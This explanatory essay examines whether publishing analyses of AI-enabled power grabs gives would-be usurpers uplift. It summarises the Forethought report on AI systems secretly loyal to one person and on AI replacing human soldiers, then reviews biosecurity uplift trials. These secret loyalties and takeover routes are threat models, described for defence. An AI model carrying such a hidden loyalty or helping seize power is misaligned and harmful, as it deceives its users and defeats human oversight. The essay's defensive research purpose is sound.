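# Measuring the uplift from publications on AI-enabled power grabs

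## Why might an analysis of AI-enabled power grabs help someone seize power?

An AI-enabled power grab is an illegitimate seizure of power by one person or a small group that depends on advanced artificial intelligence. It can happen suddenly, as an AI-enabled coup, or more slowly, as a leader already in office removes the checks on that office one by one, using AI systems for much of the work. A few researchers publish studies of how either could happen so that governments and AI companies can prevent it. These studies are a kind of governance analysis, which is published work on how institutions could fail or be taken over by the wrong people, written to help protect those institutions.

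Anyone can read these studies. Describing a weakness in how a company trains its AI systems, or in how an army takes orders, helps the people who guard against its misuse. It may also help someone who wants to exploit the weakness, though nobody knows how much.

### The Forethought report

The main example here is *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that Forethought published on 15 April 2025. Forethought is a research organisation in Oxford that works on strategy for advanced AI.

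"AI-Enabled Coups" starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to carry out orders, and their reluctance has often stopped a would-be ruler. AI systems good enough to replace those people would remove that obstacle. The paper is concerned with systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and it acknowledges that the AI of April 2025 was nowhere near this.

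"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three risk factors. A leader could replace human staff or soldiers with AI systems loyal to that leader alone. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve their users while working for one person. And a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves, leaving everyone else too weak to check their power.

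According to the paper, the likely perpetrators are leaders of frontier AI projects (the organisations that build the most capable systems), heads of state and military officials. All of them already have a lot of power.

Much of the report concerns defence. It recommends that AI companies write rules against helping with coups into their contracts with governments and into their model specs, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. It also recommends that auditors examine models and training data for secret loyalties, and that internal security be strong enough to hold against a company's own senior executives. It advises companies to share information about what their systems can do, and to share the capabilities themselves with several independent parties. It advises governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and to make sure that no single person directs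 enough of it to stage a coup.

### The worry, as the field puts it

Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, later wrote *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the subject for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The profile warns that work on the problem could backfire. It could "directly give power-seeking actors ideas", because researchers produce and spread information on how small groups could gain a great deal of power. It could also stir up opposition to safeguards among those who stand to gain from concentrated power. And it could trigger a scramble, since people who believe that everyone else is trying to consolidate power may try to seize it first.

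Only the warning about ideas depends on what a text teaches its reader. A scramble requires only the belief that rivals are trying to seize power, and a vague but alarming article could spread that belief as well as a precise one. Cutting the detail from a study therefore addresses one of these dangers and may leave the other two unchanged. 80,000 Hours adds that some safeguards may move the risk from one actor to another. Closer government oversight of AI companies, for instance, makes it harder for a company to seize power but could make it easier for government officials to do so.

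80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now but not work on it directly. It advises those who do work on it to use less adversarial language and favour work that a power-seeker would find hard to misuse. It considers measures such as audits and transparency safer in this respect than detailed threat-modelling, which means working out how an attack would go. It estimates that only a few dozen people in a handful of organisations work in the field.

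In an interview for 80,000 Hours recorded on 18 December 2025, Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Hadshar how people should handle the chance that their publications give someone dangerous ideas. Hadshar called the question difficult. Her crude example of what to avoid was a detailed and novel handbook for carrying out a coup with AI. She preferred public work to be more abstract and less detailed. She also suggested asking how much each kind of actor is likely to know already. As a non-technical person, she thought she was unlikely to spot a clever technical route that the head of an AI company had missed. But she might notice something that a head of state in a country with little AI had missed, and she saw more reason for care in that case.

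Hadshar's test is sensible, though her example covers only technical routes. The head of an AI company may know a great deal about training models but have thought little about constitutions or armies, so a political analysis could still teach them something. Hadshar offered the test tentatively, as a rough guide.

She had already changed her own work partly for such reasons. The profile began as one about AI-enabled coups, and she told 80,000 Hours that she widened it to power concentration in part because "coups" was the more inflammatory framing and likelier to turn the subject into a partisan fight. (She had also come to care more about the other ways in which power could concentrate.)

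Davidson, too, worries that the subject could become partisan. In an 80,000 Hours interview released the same day as the report, the host, Rob Wiblin, asked him what listeners could do. Davidson replied that raising awareness is plainly good for some causes but not for this one, citing polarisation. He advised people who speak prominently in public not to single out individuals, and added that they can often argue for the safeguards on other grounds, without mentioning the seizure of absolute power.

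### Why the authors published

Laboratories and governments cannot reduce a risk that they do not know about. Forethought also argues that work on safeguards has to start well before the danger is visible, because the safeguards must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, that moment could arrive quickly, and good rules are hard to write. For example, an AI system that has to refuse illegal orders needs some way to handle a constitutional crisis in which the authorities disagree about what the law is.

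They also want a broad agreement that no small group should be able to seize power, and they think it is easier to reach while nobody knows who will be in a position to try. Even powerful people then have a reason to support safeguards, since a rival could be the one who seizes power. Davidson also told 80,000 Hours that power is still widely spread, so if people understand what AI systems can do and how weak the protections are, they can demand better ones. Such an agreement seems unlikely to form around an analysis kept private.

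Restricting circulation would also be difficult because the report's recommendations are for AI companies and governments, and the report lists the people who run them as likely perpetrators. A confidential version would have to go to some of those people.

Forethought argues that many actors would be opportunists, who would try to take power only if they happened to find themselves able to do so. It therefore expects safeguards to work even though a determined leader could remove some of them, because taking away the easy opportunities may prevent most attempts. But a publication could also matter most to opportunists, since someone who has never looked for an opportunity might first notice one by reading about it, while a determined plotter will search for routes anyway. If Forethought is right about opportunism, safeguards are more valuable than they would be against determined plotters,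 but publishing an explanation of why they are needed is also more likely to help someone seize power.

### Uplift, and what it is measured against

The dispute is about uplift, which researchers define as how much a tool or text increases a person's chance of achieving something harmful. The arithmetic is the same for harmless aims, such as passing a driving theory test. As an invented example, suppose 50 out of 100 learner drivers would pass without a revision booklet, and 60 of the same 100 would pass with it. The booklet's uplift is 60 − 50 = 10 percentage points.

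The comparison depends on a counterfactual, which is how the same learner would have done without the booklet. Nobody can observe this directly, because each learner takes a given test either with the booklet or without it. Comparing people who bought the booklet with people who did not could overstate its effect, because the buyers may be keener and might have passed anyway.

A randomised controlled trial avoids this problem. The experimenter assigns people at random to receive the booklet or not, then compares the results. With enough people, the two groups will be much alike in keenness and everything else, so the group without the booklet shows roughly how the other group would have done without it. Researchers in biosecurity have used this design to test whether AI helps novices with laboratory work.

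The base rate is how often an event happens in a given population and period. Among the learners without the booklet, it is 50 in 100. The same proportional improvement makes a larger absolute difference when the base rate is higher. A booklet that raises everyone's chance of passing by a fifth adds 10 percentage points where half the learners would pass without it, but only 0.2 points where one in a hundred would.

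Measuring a report's uplift to a would-be usurper means comparing them with one who never sees the report but can still read other published work. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, asked how coups work without AI, Davidson drew his answer largely from Naunihal Singh's academic book *Seizing Power*. That book, which the Forethought report also cites, was in print more than a decade before the report. What a reader could have learned from Singh counts as uplift from the report only if the report prompted them to look for it. Any other uplift has to come from what was new in April 2025, mainly the account of what AI changes and the gathering of scattered points into one argument.

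The base rate, the starting probability to which any uplift would be added, is harder to estimate and remains a guess. According to the dataset that Forethought uses, there were over 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, more than three a year, but hardly any in mature democracies. Forethought doubts that this record will remain a good guide, because it depends on soldiers staying loyal to democratic institutions, and automated forces might not stay loyal. There is no past record of coups that depend on AI in the way Forethought describes. When Wiblin asked Davidson for the probability of a tiny group seizing control of the United States, Davidson said that any number would be made up, though he told 80,000 Hours that he was not confident enough to put it below 1%. Wiblin put it a fair bit higher.

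### Why the size matters

Authors usually decide how much detail to publish, rather than whether to publish at all. They can warn in general terms that AI might weaken the checks on a head of state, explain which institutions are exposed and under what conditions, or go into specifics. Each increase in detail is likely to help defenders and may also help an attacker.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a power grab in some country over the next decade is 2% if the authors publish only a general warning. A more detailed version would lower that chance by 0.3 percentage points, because defenders would close routes they would otherwise have missed. If the extra detail also raises the chance by 0.01 points by helping attackers (the gross uplift), the net effect after everyone has responded is a 0.29-point reduction, so the detailed version is worth publishing. If the gross uplift is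 0.5 points, the net effect is a 0.2-point increase, and publishing the detailed version makes the country less safe. The authors can't tell from the text alone which case they are in.

Leaving out detail has a drawback too, because a study that is too abstract won't persuade the people who would have to act on it. Forethought's table of proposed rules lists the kind of coup each rule would prevent. Several of these rules are expensive or inconvenient. An official who has to pay for two suppliers of military AI when one would do will want to know why the second is needed, and answering means describing the threat. 80,000 Hours is probably right that safeguards are harder to misuse than threat models, but the case for a safeguard usually includes some of the threat model.

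Hadshar's preference for less detail is a reasonable default when the uplift is unknown. But to decide how much detail to leave out, an author needs at least a rough idea of how large the uplift is.

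## What exactly would have to be estimated?

The effect of a publication on the risk of power grabs is the difference between two totals, one for a world in which it appears and one for a world in which it doesn't. Each total is the expected number of successful power grabs in a year. To calculate it, take every person or group capable of attempting one, multiply the chance that they try during the year by the chance that they succeed if they try, and add up the products. With *a* for the chance of an attempt, *s* for the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *i* standing for each actor in turn:

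R = Σ (aᵢ × sᵢ)

net effect = R with the publication − R without it

A positive net effect means publication made successful power grabs more likely. Gross uplift is the same subtraction, but with defenders acting as they would have without the publication. The difference then comes entirely from the publication's effect on people who might seize power.

Engineers have long broken rare disasters into parts like this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. That study split a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller events, gave each one a probability and combined the probabilities. Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a framework used in computer security, combines the frequency of attacks, the vulnerability of the target and the size of the loss.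 The formula above has no term for loss, so it counts the seizure of a small country the same as the seizure of a nuclear power.

The method works best when analysts can list the possible failures in advance. Jackson and colleagues doubt that analysts can do this for advanced AI, and political plots are not much easier to list. The chance of an attempt also depends on the chance of success, because people who expect to succeed are more likely to try. A safeguard that halves the chance of success may also reduce the number of attempts, and an estimate that changed only *s* would miss that part of the benefit.

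### How a publication changes the total

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom catalogues the kinds of hazard but does not try to determine how common or serious they are. His catalogue therefore helps show which terms in the formula a publication could change, but not by how much.

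Reading an analysis might give someone the idea of seizing power, which would raise *a*. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard when a general idea is enough to create the risk without detailed instructions. He adds that drawing attention to an idea can be dangerous even if it is already public. An adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm for one that would work, so a text that picks out the most promising few saves a lot of searching. The better a governance analysis identifies the weaknesses that most need fixing, the more useful it could be to an attacker.

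A publication might also make people afraid that their rivals are about to seize power. Bostrom calls this a norm hazard, because some norms survive only while people expect each other to follow them. In his example, a person benefits from being honest in a mostly honest society but loses out in a corrupt one. The scramble that 80,000 Hours warns about could start in the same way, among generals who no longer expect each other to obey the constitution, and it could raise *a* for many actors at once.

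Someone who already intends to seize power might use the analysis to improve their plan, which would raise *s*. Bostrom's clearest examples of harmful detail are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. A governance analysis contains nothing as directly usable, but it could still help a plotter avoid a mistake. It could instead persuade the plotter that the plan is hopeless, which would lower *a*.

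Finally, defenders may read the analysis and close the route. That lowers *s*, and it lowers *a* too if potential attackers notice the new safeguard and give up.

The estimate also has to specify what would have happened without the publication. Authors may never have written the analysis, or they may have written it and visibly withheld it. Bostrom points out that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can advertise its value. Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. If people know that a report on power grabs exists and that its authors consider it too dangerous to publish, some of the attention hazard exists even without publication.

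### An example with twenty actors

Suppose twenty people or small groups are in a position to attempt an AI-enabled power grab. Each has a 0.5% chance of trying in a given year, and each attempt has a 20% chance of success. All the numbers in this example are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| Situation | Yearly chance of an attempt, per actor | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected successful grabs per year |
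|---|---|---|---|
| No publication | 0.5% | 20% | 0.02 |
| Publication, no response from defenders | 0.55% | 22% | 0.0242 |
| Publication, and defenders cut success by a quarter | 0.55% | 16.5% | 0.01815 |
| Break-even | 0.55% | about 18.2% | 0.02 |

Without the publication, the total is 20 × 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.02 successful power grabs a year, or one every fifty years on average. The publication raises both chances by a tenth, to 0.55% and 22%. Because the formula multiplies them, the total rises by 21%, to 0.0242, and the gross uplift is 0.0042 grabs a year. If defenders respond by cutting the chance of success by a quarter, from 22% to 16.5%, the total falls to 0.01815, about 9% lower than it would have been without the publication.

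To break even, defenders have to cut the chance of success from 22% to about 18.2%, a reduction of roughly 17%, which brings the total back to 0.02. If they cut it by less, publication has increased the risk. The gross uplift is the same in every case, so knowing it precisely would not tell an author whether to publish.

This break-even point does not depend on the number of actors or their starting chance of trying. With forty actors, or with a starting chance of 0.05%, defenders would still need a cut of about 17%. Nobody has a reliable base rate for AI-enabled power grabs, so it is useful that an author might be able to work out whether publication does more good than harm without one. The base rate still determines how much good or harm it does. In the example, once defenders respond, there are 0.00185 fewer grabs a year than there would be without the publication, or one fewer in about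 540 years. If the starting risk were ten times higher, it would be one fewer in 54 years.

The shortcut fails when actors differ. Suppose ten of the twenty run AI companies, the other ten are heads of state, and the new safeguards work only against the companies. The chance of success falls to 16.5% for the company leaders and stays at 22% for the heads of state. The total is then about 0.0212, which is 6% higher than without the publication, even though the safeguards are as strong as before where they apply. A safeguard that made heads of state more likely to succeed would raise the total further. 80,000 Hours raises this possibility for government oversight of AI companies.

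Uplift therefore has to be estimated separately for each actor, or at least for each group. A complete set of such estimates would create a small problem, because it would show who has the best chance of seizing power. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure for AI risk models, which would make sense here too.

### Why uplift has no single value

In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would hold back the full version of GPT-2, its text generator, because people might misuse it. Some researchers objected with arguments from computer security, saying that attackers could easily build such a system and that defenders needed to study it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether arguments that work for software flaws also work for AI research, and set out the factors that decide whether a publication helps attackers or defenders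 more.

On the attackers' side, Shevlane and Dafoe first considered counterfactual possession, the possibility that an attacker would have obtained the knowledge without the publication. An attacker might work it out alone, hear it from another attacker or read it somewhere else. The next factor was attackers' ability to absorb and apply what they read. This depends on whether they would come across the text and understand it, how much else they would need, and whether they could attack using knowledge meant for defence.

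Different readers therefore get different amounts of help. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not capable enough to discover it. With software, this zone can include people with almost no skill, because someone else may have written a program that carries out the whole attack. But an analysis of power grabs does not supply an army or control of an AI company, so its uplift for nearly everyone is close to zero. The readers who matter are the few who already have most of what they need and may lack only the idea or one piece of the plan.

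Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against looking only at the most sophisticated attackers, because a publication that teaches them nothing may still help many weaker ones. Only a small group of actors is capable of a power grab, but the warning still applies within that group, because some members will have thought about the subject much less than others.

Uplift also depends on what else is public. Suppose five articles describe the same weakness in a country's constitution, and any one of them is enough to understand it. Withdrawing one would make almost no difference, so each has an uplift near zero, though the five together may have a large one. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than excuse themselves on the grounds that someone else will publish soon or that earlier work already covers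 most of it. That seems right for setting a common policy. But the uplift of a single report is different from the uplift of a whole literature, so an estimate of one can't be used as an estimate of the other.

Uplift also depends on the time horizon. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) calculates this effect for AI models that anyone can download. It assumes that each actor who lacks the model obtains an adequate substitute at a constant yearly rate λ, so the chance of still being without one after *t* years is e^(−λt). If the capability is worth *q* to that actor, releasing the model adds *q* × e^(−λt) to the value the actor could expect to have at that date.

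Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 per year, which means an average wait of just over a year. After one year, release adds about 39% of the full value. After five years it adds less than 1%, because the adversary would almost certainly have found a substitute by then anyway. Someone who isn't looking has a rate near zero, so for that person release adds nearly the full value at any date. An analysis of power grabs could therefore make a lasting difference to someone who had never thought of seizing power, but only a brief one to a determined plotter.

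The same calculation applies to defenders. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 per year and adversaries at 0.2. After a year, release has added about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' expected capability as to the defenders', because most of the defenders would already have had a substitute. If the rates were swapped, defenders would gain more. Commey chose all these values for illustration, and the model treats possession as all or nothing. That suits a file, but political knowledge is less clear-cut, since a leader can know every clause of an emergency law without ever having thought of abusing it.

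AI may shorten the period in which a publication matters. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of software flaws, argues that as AI makes flaws very easy to find, attackers will find them with or without disclosure. If AI systems became equally good at finding weaknesses in institutions, an analysis published today would soon add little for anyone with access to those systems, and the heads of AI companies would be among the first to have access. But AI may take longer to make political analysis redundant, because a theory about how an army would respond to an unlawful order is harder to test than a suspected software flaw, which a hacker can check by running the program.

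### How quickly can defenders respond?

The twenty-actor example assumed that defenders respond immediately. In software they often respond quickly, which is why the case for disclosure is strong there. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users may receive it automatically.

Their list of factors for defenders begins with the two they also apply to attackers, counterfactual possession and the ability to absorb and apply the knowledge. They add the number of people who will work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how difficult it is to spread. The last two change most when the problem is outside software. In 2003, for example, a researcher published a method for deriving a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only completely effective remedy was to give up master keys,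 and someone would have had to change the locks by hand.

Shevlane and Dafoe think that social systems are often as hard to change as physical ones, because people may rely on the feature that makes a system vulnerable. They describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, and nobody wants to give that up. Armies have a similar weakness, since soldiers who obey promptly are useful both to a legitimate government and to a usurper, and no reform can remove the danger without making them somewhat less useful. For reasons like these, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They were writing about technical research, but their argument about social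 systems applies at least as well to political institutions.

Laws have an advantage over locks because a changed law applies everywhere, but getting a legislature to change one is slow. The US Electoral Count Act of 1887 governed how Congress counted the electoral votes for president. Protect Democracy's *Understanding the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022* (2024) describes a statute that stayed largely the same for well over a century despite its ambiguous language. Election Law Blog (2022) noted that the law's gaps became evident in the elections of 2000 and 2020. The Cato Institute recounts that Congress passed the first overhaul in 2022, about two years after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The defenders therefore had the information they needed for most of the 22 years after the 2000 election, but did not act on it until someone had tried to exploit the ambiguities.

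Delay matters because attackers can use a publication immediately. In the twenty-actor example, the publication adds 0.0042 expected grabs in each year before the safeguards arrive and prevents 0.00185 in each year afterwards. Over ten years, these effects cancel out if the safeguards take about three years to arrive. If the safeguards took 22 years, they would have to last another fifty to make up for the extra risk. This assumes that the attackers' advantage persists the whole time. If the attackers would soon have found the weakness themselves, the extra risk would fade and the safeguards would not have to last as long.

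One old statute is weak evidence, and publicity can sometimes speed up fixes. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, examined when governments should release information that terrorists could use. They argue that revealing a target's weaknesses can be a net benefit if the target would otherwise remain poorly defended. Their example is a series of US Government Accountability Office reports on weak defences at commercial nuclear power plants, which helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter security standards. An analysis of power grabs resembles those reports in that it describes known weaknesses to people who are reluctant to fix them.

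The nuclear industry, though, had regulators who could impose the standards, and the plant owners were not the people likely to attack the plants. Some safeguards against power grabs need the consent of heads of state and leaders of AI projects, who are among the people Forethought considers likely perpetrators. None of Shevlane and Dafoe's factors quite covers this. The two consider how readily people will adopt a solution, but assume that attackers and defenders are different people. When the same person could be either, publication may tell that person about a weakness and let them decide whether to repair it.

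Some safeguards will also take longer to repair than others. An AI company can change the rules for its own systems in weeks if its leaders agree, without waiting for a legislature. A country may need years to change its emergency powers or its military chain of command. An author could reasonably expect defenders to reach the 17% cut in time for the company's weakness but not for the country's, even if the two descriptions were equally useful to an attacker.

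## How is uplift measured in biosecurity?

Biosecurity researchers have tried to measure uplift by experiment. They worry that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could help people with little training make biological weapons. They can't test this directly, so they run randomised controlled trials in which volunteers, some with language models and some without, attempt harmless tasks that need similar skills.

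*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Most of the team work at Active Site, a non-profit research group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, partly funded the trial. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

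### A trial with 153 novices

Hong's team advertised at universities around Boston, on social media and at community events. Applicants had to be adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. The team paid them by the hour, with a bonus for finishing. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models.

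An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The second could use search engines, textbooks, scientific papers and YouTube, but the team blocked every AI tool it knew of, including the AI summaries above search results. Neither group could email or message anyone for help. The comparison therefore measures what the models add to an ordinary internet search, which is the right counterfactual because a real attacker would have the internet anyway.

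The tasks imitated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, which biologists call reverse genetics. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The virus was harmless, and the team designed the tasks so that they were not dangerous in combination. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out a method and pick the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions.

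Two coordinators collected and shuffled the samples, so the staff who assessed them didn't know which group each came from. The team had also registered in advance a primary endpoint, the one result by which it would judge the trial. A participant reached it by completing all three central tasks: growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus.

### What the results show

Four of the 77 people with language models reached the primary endpoint (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The p-value was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time.

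The trial doesn't show that the models were useless. Only nine people succeeded, so two or three more successes in either group would have changed the result considerably. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be, and with the models multiplying it by more than two and a half.

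The 5.2% figure also doesn't measure how likely a novice with a chatbot is to make a dangerous virus. The team supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to manage without that help, but could spend longer than eight weeks and ask other people for advice.

More people succeeded at the individual tasks, so those results are a little more informative. With language models, 68.8% of participants completed the cell-growing task, against 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5% (p = 0.025). This second comparison is weaker than it looks because leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups less alike. The team also did not adjust for having tested several tasks, which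 makes it more likely that one would show a difference by chance.

Hong and colleagues also measured how far people got before they gave up or ran out of time. They tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the language-model group completed the step. The models seem to have helped people start and make progress, even if few people finished. This could matter a good deal for an attacker with more time.

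After seeing how few people had finished, the team fitted a Bayesian model, which combines evidence from all five tasks while allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that language models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the Bayesian model's assumptions hold. The estimated probability that language models helped at all was 85.5%.

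That is the most useful number in the paper, but it applies to a single task. For completing all three central tasks, the same analysis gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The raw count gave a ratio below 1, at 0.79, but it depends on nine people, while the analysis also draws on tasks in which more people succeeded. Both intervals include 1, the ratio that would mean no effect. Because the team chose this analysis after the results were in, it is weaker evidence than the registered test. It does suggest that the average benefit from the models of mid-2025 was modest, and probably not a tripling.

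### Why the models did not help more

One explanation for the result was that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. On this view, a chatbot can describe a procedure, but a novice will still get it wrong in the lab. The participants' opinions partly fit this explanation, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

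Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, a research organisation, later reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) concluded that bad advice was also to blame. They looked at the DNA task, which begins with choosing materials, a step that can be done entirely on a computer. Hong's team had recorded 56 people in the language-model group as requesting the right materials, of whom 12 went on to succeed. But many had requested several options, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis found that only 29 people had attempted the practical work with materials and a method that could have succeeded. The success rate in the practical work was therefore as high as 12 in 29 (41%), rather than 12 in 56 (21%).

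Rodriguez and colleagues add that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If so, repeating the trial today could find more uplift even with equally inexperienced volunteers. The estimate of 1.4 is specific to the models tested and the people who used them in the summer of 2025.

### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong's team planned for a high power of 90%, but they assumed that 18.8% of people would finish the central tasks without language models and 40.4% with them. In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% without and 27% with. Both sets of predictions were too high, and low success rates leave a trial with much less power. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial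 had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%.

Suppose language models raise the chance of full success from 5% to 7%, a 1.4-fold increase. In a trial with 76 people in each group, about four would succeed without the models and about five with them. Chance alone would often move either number up or down by two, so nobody could tell whether the models had helped.

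The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With rates of 5% and 7%, this becomes

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,200

The trial would need about 2,200 people in each group, or 4,400 altogether, which is about 29 times as many as in Hong's trial. About 110 people would then succeed without the models and 154 with them, a difference large enough to distinguish from chance. A trial with 76 people in each group would detect the same difference only about 8% of the time.

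Rarer outcomes need even larger trials. A rise from 0.5% to 0.7% is the same 1.4-fold increase, but detecting it would take more than 23,000 people in each group.

### Trials by the developers

Most trials avoid this problem by scoring something easier than laboratory work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run several in which people write a plan. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes one that gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts then graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of an assessment of seven AI developers, reports that each group had eight to ten people and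 that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. It lists no such trial for the other six developers.

Anthropic published the results in a system card, the report on testing that a developer releases with a new model. *Primers • Claude 4*, an online summary, gives an average score of 25% for the control group and 63% for people using Claude Opus 4, each plus or minus 13 percentage points. That is an uplift of 2.53 times. Above 2.8 times, Anthropic would have considered the risk unacceptable without stronger safeguards. Anthropic judged the result close enough to the threshold to matter, and applied the stronger safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution.

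With margins this wide, the gap between 2.53 and 2.8 means very little. The ratio would be 50/38, or about 1.3, if the two scores were at the closest ends of their ranges, and 76/12, or more than 6, if they were at the farthest ends. Anthropic was therefore right not to treat a result just under the threshold as reassuring.

The trial found a clear difference with so few people partly because it scored every participant. In Hong's trial, nearly everyone failed the main test, so most participants contributed little information. But a plan's score doesn't measure its chance of success. A plan that scores 63% may contain a mistake that would ruin it, and someone who writes a better plan may not be able to carry it out. Anthropic calls these trials imperfect proxies because they leave out practical skill, access to materials and persistence.

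Trials from 2026 also count serious mistakes. *Section 2* of an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, describes a trial in which people wrote virology protocols. Those using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In a separate trial on planning a catastrophe, the graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model's help and likely to succeed. It is useful to report both improvement and likelihood of success, because a model can greatly improve a plan that still has no real chance of succeeding.

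OpenAI's January 2024 study belongs to the same tradition. Hong and colleagues class it with research on planning and finding information through text, rather than laboratory work. RAND's red-team study of attack plans, from the same period, found no statistically significant difference between plans written with language models and those written with the internet alone.

Other researchers score answers to questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without language models on a range of biology problems that people can solve at a computer, some of them long. The Hindustan Times, in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, reported that novices with models scored 28% on a difficult virology test, while leading experts had averaged 22%. Measuring uplift, though, requires comparing those novices with novices who had no model. The models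 alone scored between 55% and 61%, so the novices got much less out of them than they could have.

These tests are becoming less informative as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that AI systems scored close to perfectly on most public multiple-choice tests in this area. Such a score shows that a model knows the material, but shows little about whether a novice could use that knowledge.

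Few trials besides Hong's have scored laboratory work, and those few were tiny. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people and found no evidence of uplift, though the tasks were basic and even the people without Claude did surprisingly well. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot that compared people using OpenAI's o1 model and the internet with people using the internet alone. The pilot was too small to give a statistically significant result, and the paper describes it as more useful for observing how people work with an AI system and for finding points where controls might stop misuse.

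Trials that score written plans and quizzes have tended to produce larger and clearer effects than laboratory trials. Some of the difference is probably real, because models are better at supplying information than at teaching someone to handle cells, but it also reflects what each kind of trial can detect. A developer who wants a clear answer quickly has a reason to choose a written test, although laboratory trials are closer to the harm people worry about.

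### What good practice requires

In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) set out 33 guidelines for trials like these, based on practice in medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. They wrote the guidelines partly because "uplift" has no agreed meaning. Some organisations use it for any improvement in what people can do with AI, and others only for help with causing harm.

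The first question in the guidelines is whether a trial measures what it is meant to measure, which is known as construct validity. Kelly and colleagues warn that AI can raise a score by making an answer longer or more fluent without making the person any more capable. This is a risk in trials where participants write plans, but not in lab trials where they have to keep cells alive. Kelly and colleagues recommend that graders work without knowing who had AI, and that researchers check whether different graders give similar scores.

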